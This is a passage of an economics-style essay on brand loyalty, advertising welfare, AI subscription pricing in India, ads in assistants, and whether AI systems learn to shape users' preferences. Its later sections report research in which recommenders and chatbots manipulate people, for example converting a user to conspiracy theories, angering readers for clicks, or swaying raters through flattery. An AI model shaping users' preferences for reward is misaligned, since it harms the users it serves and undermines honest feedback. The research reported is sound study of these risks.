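The effects of advertising have a half-life of weeks or months, while the effects of brand experience have a half-life of decades. This is partly because a person who moves at 30 has had up to 30 years of experience with the old brand, while a campaign may last six weeks. Brand capital that wears away slowly also builds up slowly. Bronnenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two equally popular brands, one of which cuts its price by about 15% for a year. Its share rises at once from 50% to 56.2%, then falls to 50.1% when the price goes back up. Only 1.6% of the initial gain remains, although it lasts for a long time. At 5% interest, all the later extra sales together would be worth about a fifth as much as the extra sales in the year of the discount.

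Advertising might have a similar lasting effect. If doubling a brand's television advertising raised its sales by 2% for a year, and the effect worked as it did for the price cut, sales afterwards would be about 0.03% higher. None of the advertising studies could detect such a small difference. The response to an advertisement could therefore fade quickly even if the purchases it causes have a very durable effect.

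The two studies' methods also detect effects of different lengths, so neither could have found the other's result. The large television study couldn't detect effects that last for many years, and in the migration study an adjustment that took a few months would look like part of the immediate jump.

The causes differ as well. Someone who likes a coffee buys it again, which adds to their experience of it, whereas seeing an advertisement doesn't usually cause a person to see the next one. Use can also protect mistaken beliefs, because people who always buy the same brand never find out how good the others are. Bronnenberg and Dubé report that 91% of pharmacists' purchases of over-the-counter painkillers are unbranded, compared with 65% for shoppers in general. Other shoppers evidently prefer the brands partly because they don't know that the contents are the same. If much brand capital consists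 of such beliefs, it could disappear far faster than 2.6% a year once people learned more, as happened to some extent when researchers paid Google users to try Bing.

The migration study can't separate these explanations. It models brand capital as a record of past purchases, but people who lived where a brand was popular also saw more of its advertising and more neighbours using it. Past experience mattered more in heavily advertised categories and in those where people use the product in front of others with the label showing, such as beer and ketchup. The depreciation rate was about the same across categories. Since preferences also lasted in categories with little advertising or visibility, use probably has a lasting effect of its own.

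A single constant depreciation rate is unlikely to describe all preferences formed by use. In the brand capital model, a discount lasting a week or two would barely affect later choices, yet Dubé and colleagues found a substantial effect on the next purchase. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term loyalty and long-term brand capital are separate phenomena. Short-term loyalty can form in a single shopping trip and end just as quickly, while brand capital takes years to build. The evidence is thinnest for cases in between, such as a product that someone uses every day for a year and then gives up.

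## By which preferences should a change in preferences be judged?

Someone who grew up drinking Folgers and then moved to a city where Maxwell House is more popular may come to prefer Maxwell House. Whether the earlier or the later purchases were a small mistake depends on whether we judge them by the new preference or the old one. The choice matters little for coffee, but the same problem arises whenever a company or an AI system changes what someone wants. Economists have argued about it since the 1920s, mostly in connection with advertising.

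### What the advertisement did

The answer depends partly on whether advertising changes tastes, informs people or adds to their enjoyment of a product.

If advertising changes tastes, that would explain why campaigns that tell people almost nothing can work. The economist Nicholas Kaldor added in 1950 that even the facts in an advertisement come from an interested party, and concluded that most advertising is persuasive. But it is hard to decide which tastes people should have kept. In a 1928 paper, Braithwaite treated the tastes people had before a campaign as their true ones. Earlier advertising may have shaped those tastes too, since a person raised in a Folgers city had probably seen a good deal of Folgers advertising.

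If advertising informs people, they should choose better because they know more. Phillip Nelson extended this argument in 1974 to advertisements that contain no facts. He argued that extra customers are worth most to the firms that offer the best deals, partly because people buy good products again, so these firms have the most reason to advertise. Even someone who follows advertisements without thinking will then tend to find good products. Richard Schmalensee objected in 1978 that a worse product may cost less to make, so its seller may earn more on each sale and advertise more.

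Truthful firms may also advertise too much or too little. Creane and Manduchi (2019) write in *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets* that firms supply too much informative advertising in an influential 1984 model by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, but that the model assumes every consumer receives at least one advertisement. Creane and Manduchi model the firms differently and find that they advertise too little, regardless of how many consumers receive an advertisement.

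On the complementary view, advertisements are like popcorn at the cinema, which people enjoy more because of the film. This would explain why people pay attention to Coca-Cola commercials that contain no new information. It also fits a psychological study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it, when they presumably had less use for the information. But nobody can observe how much enjoyment an advertisement adds, so the theory rules out very little.

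### One campaign, three verdicts

Suppose a firm makes sunglasses for £2 a pair. At £10 nobody would buy them, and each pound off the price brings in ten more buyers. The firm makes the most profit by charging £6 and selling 40 pairs. It then spends £70 on a campaign that makes everyone willing to pay £2 more, so it raises the price to £7 and sells 50 pairs. Its profit before the cost of the campaign rises from £160 to £250, so the campaign leaves it £20 better off.

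Economists measure a buyer's gain as the most they would have paid minus the price. Before the campaign, the 40 buyers would have paid £8 on average for the sunglasses but paid £6, so together they gained £80. Afterwards, the 50 buyers would have paid £9.50 on average but paid £7, so they gained £125. By their old tastes, though, the sunglasses were worth only £7.50 on average to those 50 buyers, which reduces the gain after the campaign to £25. By the new tastes, the original 40 buyers gained £160 before the campaign, because they paid £6 for sunglasses worth £10.

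| Tastes used | Buyers' gain before | Buyers' gain after | Change for buyers | Change including the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes at both dates | £80 | £25 | −£55 | −£35 |
| New tastes at both dates | £160 | £125 | −£35 | −£15 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | £80 | £125 | +£45 | +£65 |

If the campaign had cost £45 instead of £70, the judgments based on the old and new tastes would also have conflicted with each other, with an overall loss of £10 measured by the old tastes and an overall gain of £10 measured by the new.

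Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, which appeared in a journal in 1978, judged both dates by the same tastes, trying first the old and then the new. They found that when advertising raises the price, a monopolist does too much of it by either standard. In the example, each of the original 40 buyers pays £1 more. That £40 counts towards the firm's profit, but it is only money moving from customers to the firm. For a small increase in advertising,

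gain to society ≈ gain in profit − (original sales × rise in price).

A firm that maximises its profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. The gain to society at that point is therefore negative, and society would be better off if the firm advertised slightly less. It hardly matters whether this is judged by old or new tastes, because the two give almost the same result for a small change. Dixit and Norman found that the case that firms advertise too much was even stronger in markets with several firms.

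The argument holds only if advertising raises the price, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence on whether it does. If a campaign only tells more people that a product exists, and each unit costs the same to make, a monopolist has no reason to change its price. It then advertises too little, because it can't collect all the benefit that new customers receive.

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, raised a more basic objection. The campaign makes each of the original 40 pairs worth £2 more to its buyer, or £80 in all. Dixit and Norman acknowledge that their method leaves this out, but Fisher and McGowan wanted to include it because buyers may really value the prestige of an advertised brand. Including it turns the buyers' £35 loss, as judged by the new tastes, into a £45 gain.

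Dixit and Norman (1979) replied in the same issue, under the same title. Their method requires the same standard before and after the campaign. If the standard could change too, a campaign might appear to benefit people just by making them report larger numbers. But if advertising really did make the sunglasses glamorous, judging both dates by the new tastes credits the earlier buyers with glamour that didn't exist yet.

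Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap in the result for new tastes. Dixit and Norman had assumed that the people who would value the product most after the campaign were already getting it before. This may not be true when there is more than one consumer. A skier who had never heard of the sunglasses might value them more than any existing buyer, and the campaign would help by getting the sunglasses to that skier.

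Which preferences to use depends on what the campaign did. If it merely changed tastes, it is reasonable to judge by the old ones. If it truthfully told people that the sunglasses block more ultraviolet light than they had thought, the new valuation is right both before and after the campaign, because earlier buyers were getting the protection without knowing it. Those buyers lose from the campaign because the firm can now charge them for that protection. If the campaign created real glamour, Fisher and McGowan's comparison seems right.

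### Preferences that never change

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to explain behavior without assuming that tastes change. They suggested treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their theory, people ultimately want things like prestige, which they produce from what they buy, their time and their knowledge.

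Suppose a £50 pair of sunglasses gives its owner 10 units of prestige, at £5 a unit. If an advertisement doubles this to 20 units, prestige costs £2.50 a unit. The owner may buy more sunglasses because prestige has become cheaper, although their taste for it hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker explain a growing love of music similarly. Listening builds skill, which makes each later hour more rewarding. Brand capital could fit this description too, if experience with a brand of coffee makes each later cup more enjoyable.

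This can be useful for predicting behaviour but is less useful for judging it. Stigler and Becker say that the advertisement works if it makes people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that they are getting more from the product. If people are wrong, they only imagine that they are getting more prestige for their money. Stigler and Becker also conclude that people who use heroin after correctly foreseeing the consequences are better off than if someone had stopped them. This conclusion follows from the assumption that tastes are fixed, not from evidence about heroin users. Stigler and Becker defend the assumption as a productive way to do research and say that nobody can prove it directly.

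*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats an advertisement as something that itself affects a person's well-being. An advertisement can make a product more worth having and still be unpleasant to watch. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes Becker and Murphy's view that many radio and television advertisements increase demand by making people anxious, envious or guilty. On this account, the programmes compensate viewers for watching the advertisements.

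This makes the last row of the table less reassuring. Suppose the campaign had made people ashamed of their old sunglasses, and a new pair was worth £2 more because it relieved the shame. The firm would sell just as many pairs. But if the shame did more than £65 worth of harm, including harm to people who bought nothing, the campaign would have made people worse off overall. So keeping preferences fixed doesn't settle whether advertising is good for people, because their purchases alone don't show how it affects them.

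### When an AI system can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, pose the same problem for AI. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes, possibly by chance, and the system receives a reward. Normally one reward function scores every step. In their version the score also depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action *a* affects both the next situation *s*′ and the person's next state θ′, with probabilities

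*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

People in different states may score the same action differently, so the model doesn't determine what the system should do until someone decides whose scores to use.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them. In this state he gives the system 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He then gives 100 points for more of them and −100 for nothing. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state. Over three steps, the totals are as follows:

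| Whose scores count | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

These correspond to the standards in the sunglasses example. The initial Bob's preferences correspond to the old tastes and the final Bob's to the new ones, while scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that moment is Fisher and McGowan's method. The sunglasses buyers lost even by their new tastes because the price went up, but Bob doesn't pay a price, so nothing comparable counts against converting him once he approves of it.

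Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the scores are right, adding them up to conclude that Bob gains from becoming a conspiracy theorist assumes that 100 points from the original Bob are worth as much as 100 from the converted Bob. The original Bob could try to protect himself by giving a much lower score, but the converted Bob could then give a higher one, and so on without end.

Existing systems already make this choice implicitly. A recommender that maximises total clicks scores each step by the user's state at the time. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward because an answer may already have swayed the person judging it. It could do so by flattery or by hiding information. (They also see a resemblance to an objective that looks only one step ahead, and all these comparisons are approximate.)

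### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows what the system would do with Bob under each one if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences that count | With Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Does nothing | Can keep people as they were |
| Real-time reward | Those at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
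| Final reward | Those at the end | Converts him | Ignores earlier objections |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Does nothing | Misses delayed harm and makes systems less capable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Does nothing | Can't aim for anything better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, which must develop as they would have without the system | Does nothing | May allow hardly any action |
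| Privileged reward | A set chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Requires a moral judgement |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Does nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Under initial reward, which judges outcomes by the preferences Bob started with, the system can't raise its score by changing the standard. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will win him back if he loses interest. Regularly asking Bob for his latest preferences might not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

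Judging by initial reward can even turn people against the preferences it is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that acts on this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. Judging by natural shifts gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

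Myopic reward prevents slow persuasion but not quick persuasion. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose a clickbait headline that pleases a user today, even if it makes them trust the recommendations less tomorrow. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they also prove that, in a simple class of cases with a long enough horizon, real-time reward favours influencing a person if their average score is higher after their preferences change than it could be without the change.

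Constrained real-time reward rules out any effect on how preferences develop, even a good one. This would be a strange requirement for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users often want to change. ParetoUD instead allows influence if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Among such plans, it picks one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed judging nudges in a similar way, by whether people approve both before and after. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because the nudge may have produced it. The sunglasses campaign would fail such a test for the buyers as a group, since they lose by both their old and their new tastes.

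Natural shifts, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. For a social media feed, doing nothing could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts or having no platform at all.

Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen an objective, it can always be written as a single fixed reward function that includes the person's state, much as Becker and Murphy included advertisements in people's fixed preferences. This doesn't settle which preferences should judge the change, because it doesn't help the designer choose the objective.

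The scores can't settle the choice either. In another of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but she will once she has more energy. The scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, yet a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

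An investment calculation also treats the two cases alike. In both, the system gives up 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so influencing preferences yields a net gain if there are at least three steps. The goodwill model has the same limitation, because its condition for the best stock of goodwill leaves out the buyer's well-being. These models can show when changing someone's preferences benefits the investor, but not whether it harms that person.

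## Do AI companies invest in users' attachment?

AI companies have offered free subscriptions to hundreds of millions of people in India, which makes the country a good place to look for investment in users' attachment. In July 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, offered a free year of its $200 Pro plan to the 360 million customers of the mobile operator Airtel, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). Google was already giving students a free year of its assistant. In October, it offered customers of Jio, another operator, 18 free months of its AI Pro plan, which the technology writer Satyen Bordoloi reported was worth ₹35,100. On 4 November, OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, which otherwise costs ₹399 a month.

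An analyst quoted in BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* said the companies wanted to get people "hooked" before asking them to pay, which is penetration pricing. The companies haven't described it that way. An OpenAI executive presented the free year as a way to make the tools more accessible, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The same report quotes analysts who thought India's many languages would help the companies fill gaps in their training data. If data is the main benefit, an offer could be worthwhile even if every user left when it ended.

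As an investment in future subscribers, a free year doesn't need to convert many people. Suppose a user costs ₹50 a month to serve, or ₹600 for the year. Someone who then starts paying ₹399 a month brings in ₹349 after that cost. If 5% of payers leave each month, the average payer stays for 20 months and is worth ₹6,980, ignoring interest. The company breaks even if about 9% of its free users become payers, or 17% if payers leave twice as fast. (The cost is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out people who would have paid anyway.)

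### What happened when the free year ended

Perplexity's offer was one of the earliest. According to Sensor Tower figures in CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026), Perplexity had at most 2.6 million monthly users in India before the offer. The number rose to 22 million during the offer, which closed to new users in January 2026, and was still 14 million in July. If the extra users peaked in January and the same share left each month, their half-life was about eight months. But anyone who signed up in January had a free subscription until the following January, so many of the 14 million hadn't yet had to decide whether to pay.

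Perplexity's revenue from its Indian app rose by about 60% after the offer closed, but this is weaker evidence of attachment than it sounds. Airtel customers had a reason not to pay while the offer lasted, so revenue was probably low before the rise. The first free years ended only in July, so most of the increase probably came from people who had missed the offer. CFi.CN also points out that it's impossible to tell from the data who chose to pay and who forgot to cancel.

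The same problem will arise with ChatGPT Go, which renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). However, new subscribers pay the same price, which was also the price before the free year. British insurers charged loyal customers more than new ones, but OpenAI doesn't seem to be doing this.

OpenAI may be doing something related to investing in users' attachment. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI has offered some Indian subscribers three months at ₹99 a month when they tried to cancel. The offer reportedly appears after users say in a survey that they are leaving because of the price and are likely to switch to Google's Gemini. People who never try to leave keep paying four times as much, so the company earns more from inattentive or attached users. OpenAI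 hasn't said whether this is a deliberate policy or a test.

### Introductory prices

A price cut can have causes other than penetration pricing. If running the models has become cheaper, a company can charge less without giving up any profit. Competition is harder to separate from penetration pricing, because in the two-period model competition pushes the first price below cost. In penetration pricing, unlike in an ordinary price war, the same customers pay more later.

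Google's prices for developers have followed this pattern. Developers pay for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. On 1 December 2026, Google doubled the prices of its two main Gemini 4 models to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026). One of the models, Argon, had come out only two months earlier. But Google had labelled the first prices introductory and published the later ones weeks in advance, so developers could take both into account. New customers also pay the higher prices. This could be penetration pricing or an ordinary launch discount, and the prices alone don't show whether Google lost money at the original $2 and $10.

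Other companies planned to raise prices or cut usage and then changed course. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at the same $2 and $10 and planned to charge $3 and $15 from September. In August it made the introductory price permanent, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a dated list of price changes. In September OpenAI announced lower usage limits for its $200 plan, but a month later, after complaints, it withdrew the plan to lower them and raised limits on its Pro plans instead (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). If customers had found it hard to leave, the companies should have been able to go through with these changes. Perhaps customers could leave easily, though a company might also back down to avoid putting off new ones.

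A company can raise the effective price of a subscription by tightening its usage limits, even if the fee stays the same. In TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December 2026, ChatGPT subscribers complain about a new rule under which ordinary chats and OpenAI's coding tool Codex draw on one shared allowance. OpenAI said people might use up their allowance as much as 40% faster. For someone who always reaches the limit, that is like a price rise of up to 40%. An OpenAI executive called the earlier calculation a "billing mistake", presenting the change as a correction.

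Consumer prices have also fallen. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut its cheapest AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, and that Meta introduced its first paid plans, starting at $7.99. Lower costs, competition or investment in future customers could explain a cut like Google's.

We still lack a figure for the cost of serving a customer. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows usage that could cost as much as $14,000 at the prices developers pay. But those prices include a profit margin, and most subscribers presumably don't use their full allowance, so OpenAI could lose money on its heaviest users and still make money on the plan as a whole.

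### Memory, habits and favourite models

Memory makes an assistant more useful and also creates a switching cost, which lowers the value of leaving. An assistant that remembers a user's allergies plans better dinners, and a user who switches has to explain the allergies again. Kanchwala notes that ChatGPT Go has a longer memory than the free version, so a free year of Go also gives people time to build up information that they might not want to lose.

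Custom instructions and work routines have a similar effect. Programmers can have a lot invested in them, but some still switch readily. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collects online forum comments in which heavy users describe leaving Claude or the coding tool Cursor for Codex or the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly because of prices, limits and unannounced model changes. These are anecdotes, and people who leave in anger are more likely to post than people who stay.

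People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers. Withdrawing the model without warning suggests that OpenAI wasn't deliberately cultivating this attachment, but bringing it back only for subscribers made the attachment a reason to pay. Export tools can't remove this kind of switching cost, because a rival can't offer the same model.

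Memory is easier to move, because a user can ask an assistant to write down what it remembers and paste the answer into another one. EU data protection law also gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided in a machine-readable form and pass it on to another company. The right applies when a company processes the data automatically with the person's consent or under a contract. European regulators have read it as covering what people supply and what a service observes them doing, but not what the service infers about them. Old chats should therefore qualify, while an assistant's conclusions about a user's personality might not. Cabral argues that each firm gains by making it harder for its own customers to leave, so companies will probably be keener to help people import memories than export them.

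Using several assistants at once should make it easier to leave any one of them, since the user has already learned how the others work. Under the Indian offers, a Jio customer could have ChatGPT Go and Google AI Pro at the same time without paying for either. That customer counts as a user of both, so rising user numbers at one company needn't mean that anyone has left another. To measure switching, researchers would have to follow the same people across assistants. The free offers might even reduce attachment, much as paying Google users to try Bing corrected some of their beliefs about Bing.

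### Advertising inside assistants

Attached users are also worth more to a company that sells advertising. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that over 100,000 advertisers had used them by 21 October. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the August rate comes to less than a dollar a year for each, although many of those users saw no advertisements.

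*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the advertising rules that companies had published by May 2026. ChatGPT shows some users of its Free and Go plans labelled advertisements below its answers, and OpenAI says these don't influence the answers. Microsoft also puts advertisements below Copilot's answers, with a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google's advertisements can appear above, below or, in some countries, inside the AI summaries in its search results. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see on its other services. Perplexity shows products for sale but says companies can't pay to appear among related products, and Anthropic says Claude will have no advertisements.

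OpenAI also says that advertisers can't see users' chats or memories, and that ads won't appear beside sensitive topics such as health and politics (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). But Qiu and Mei note that OpenAI itself may use past chats to choose which ad to show. A long chat history could therefore help the company in two ways, by making the user less likely to leave and by helping match them with advertisers.

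Studies have found that advertising can be very effective when it is part of an AI's answer. Qiu and Mei cite one by Tang and colleagues in which 49% of users did not notice such advertisements, and another by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasion by a language model nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored products. These results don't carry over directly to a labelled box below the answer, which is more like the display advertising whose effects mostly disappeared when campaigns ended. Labels may also matter more when software does the shopping. Allouah and colleagues found that AI shopping agents penalized products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the shopping site endorsed, which would give sellers a reason to prefer unlabelled influence.

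### Four tiers of influence

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers by what it changes. The table gives an example of each tier, in which someone asks an assistant for help with a holiday and the influence benefits a hotel chain.

| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | Which product the answer mentions | The assistant recommends the chain |
| 2. Content framing | How the answer presents the options | It stresses the advantages of large chains |
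| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user or the assistant does next | It searches a booking site that favours the chain |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the user wants in later conversations | Over many trips, the user comes to prefer the chain |

In each tier, they measure influence as the chance that the user ends up with the product when the commercial intervention takes place, minus the chance without it. For the fourth tier, they write the chance of choosing product *x* as

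*P*(*x* | *u*, *c*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *u*′, *c*) *P*(*u*′ | *u*, *c*),

where *u* is the user's present preferences, *c* is the situation, and the sum runs over all the preferences *u*′ that the user might come to have. The intervention works by changing the last factor, the chance of each future set of preferences.

Suppose a traveller with no attachment to the chain books it 20% of the time, and an attached traveller books it 50% of the time. Without any influence, the unattached traveller has a 10% chance of becoming attached within a year, and repeated favourable mentions raise this to 20%. The chance of booking the chain then rises from 23% to 26%. A study would need to follow about 3,200 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Nobody could detect it from a single conversation, since each answer might look reasonable.

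Qiu and Mei write that direct evidence of commercially motivated preference shaping by deployed systems "remains limited". They consider such shaping plausible because of related research, including a study in which conversations with a language model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Researchers set up the model in that study to change beliefs, so the result doesn't show that companies are doing this to sell things, or that the same methods would change which hotels people prefer.

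They also place an assistant's stored memory in the fourth tier, because a brand recorded there can affect every later answer and does not expire on its own. In the goodwill model, this means a depreciation rate of zero. The £300 of goodwill in the earlier example would then cost £15 a year to hold instead of £75. But the traveller's own preferences may not have changed. If the assistant keeps booking the chain because of a note in its memory, deleting the note ends the effect.

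In all four tiers, the hotel chain is investing in its own brand, and the AI company is selling it a way to do so. These sales can conflict with the AI company's own investment in users' attachment to its assistant, because users who suspect that answers are for sale may leave. Such reactions can build slowly, as they did among Pandora's listeners, and ChatGPT has had advertisements for only ten months.

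### Attachment or good service?

Usage figures, like shopping receipts, can't show why people stay, but experiments could. A company could move some users' memories to a rival automatically and leave others to do it themselves. If many more people in the first group switched, having to move their memories had been keeping users from leaving, much as toll-free numbers kept customers with AT&T. The company could also let some free subscriptions expire unless the user chose to renew, and automatically renew others as paid ones. The difference in how many people paid would measure inattention.

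Testing for a change of taste would take longer. Researchers could give a random half of a group free use of one assistant for a year, then ask everyone to choose between its answers and a rival's, once with the names hidden and once with them shown. If the people who had used the assistant preferred its answers more than the others did even with the names hidden, use had probably changed what they wanted from an assistant. If they did so only when the names were shown, the more likely cause would be their beliefs about the brand.

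None of these experiments would show what the company intended. The best evidence of intent would be the company's own forecasts of what a free user will later be worth, especially if it expected people to stay because their memories or routines were hard to move. The FCA learned how insurers set their prices by asking for this kind of information, and a regulator could ask AI companies for it too.

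## Do trained AI systems learn to shape the people who reward them?

The British insurers planned their investments in customers. A trained AI system might make similar investments without anyone planning them if its rewards depend on what people do and its outputs affect what people do later.

Suppose a recommender shows a reader one post a day for ten days and earns a point for each click. The reader clicks on calm posts 50% of the time. At first they click on angry posts 40% of the time, but seeing one makes them angrier, and from then on they click on angry posts 70% of the time. Ten calm posts earn 5 points on average, while ten angry posts earn 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. The recommender therefore earns the most by showing angry posts every day, giving up a tenth of a point on the first day to gain a fifth of a point on each later day.

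Now suppose the reader had clicked on angry posts 60% of the time from the start. A recommender that counted only today's click would also show angry posts, and the reader would become just as angry. But the recommender wouldn't have invested in the reader, because it would have given up no clicks by showing the posts they were already most likely to click on.

To tell whether a system is investing in people's preferences or only pleasing them, we can check whether it gives up immediate reward, and whether it stops doing so when training no longer credits it with the later gain. The second check is needed because a badly trained system may also accept a low reward by mistake.

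### Posts, opinions and clicks

The path from posts through opinions to clicks makes a control incentive possible here, but whether one exists depends on the click rates. If angry readers clicked on angry posts only 45% of the time, the path would still exist, but calm posts would get the most clicks and the recommender would gain nothing by changing the reader's opinions.

Rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted from the reader's original opinions removes the incentive to make the reader angrier. An angry post is then worth 0.4 points every day, so ten angry posts score 4 and ten calm posts score 5. Angry posts still make the reader angrier, but that no longer increases the recommender's reward.

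But the prediction has to leave out the change in opinion. A model trained on people who had already seen many angry posts would predict a 70% click rate and so restore the incentive. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on people who have each seen only one post, or assuming that one post doesn't affect the response to the next. They also warn that removing an incentive to change one thing achieves little if the system still gains from changing something closely related. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change opinions might still gain from changing a reader's mood, and could do so with the same angry posts.

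In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour from the human writing they learn to imitate, as well as from reward. Finding such behaviour in a chatbot therefore doesn't show that the chatbot learned it from users' reactions.

### How selection can reward patience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a system only on its current reward doesn't always prevent the problem. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to act on it, given enough training and capacity, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the example with the angry posts, the incentive to anger the reader is present, but it should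 be hidden from a recommender trained only on today's click.

The researchers tested this with a game that a learner plays against its past self. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting in the current round but adds a full point to the next round's reward. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects loses half a point per round. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the current reward should have counted and the learner should have defected.

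Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes every learner's settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner's own training still favoured defecting, but learners that had cooperated earlier were now earning more, so the outer loop copied them.

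This happened even when the outer loop acted after every round, so that its time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop was picking up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is receiving the benefit. They found the same effect in Q-learning, a standard learning method, without an outer loop. The learner mostly repeated its previous action, so cooperation usually earned it 0 and defection usually lost it half a point. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

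In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary learners again guessed zero, while large populations with an outer loop often gave up accuracy in the current round to gain it later.

The researchers removed the incentive to "invest" in an environment by moving each learner to a different copy after every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This method, which they call context swapping, reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary learners, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

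The learners in these tests clearly gave up reward, and they mostly stopped when someone else collected the return. The tests involve no people, but AI companies may have outer loops of their own. Suppose a company trains several versions of a chatbot on the ratings of single replies and then keeps the version with the most returning users after a month. Although the training scores only one reply at a time, the company's choice could still favour a version that gives up some approval to bring people back.

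### Simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site, where readers become more interested in the topics they see and visit more often if they like what the site recommends. Recommenders trained with an outer loop became accurate sooner, and they changed readers' interests faster and to a greater extent. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop had changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they had changed those interests less, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders benefit from the incentive. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

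This is weaker evidence of investing than the game. The researchers built the change in interests into the simulation. An accurate recommender also strengthens readers' interests by repeatedly showing them their favourite topics, even if it never gives up an immediate click to do so.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to compare short and long planning. The simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle, and a user enjoys an item more the closer it is to their own direction. Users gradually move toward tastes that the recommendations satisfy better. Users with some tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement one step ahead and another to maximise it over the whole ten-step interaction. They also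 trained versions with a modified objective, which gave equal weight to engagement, to how well the recommendations suited users' initial tastes, and to how well they suited the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
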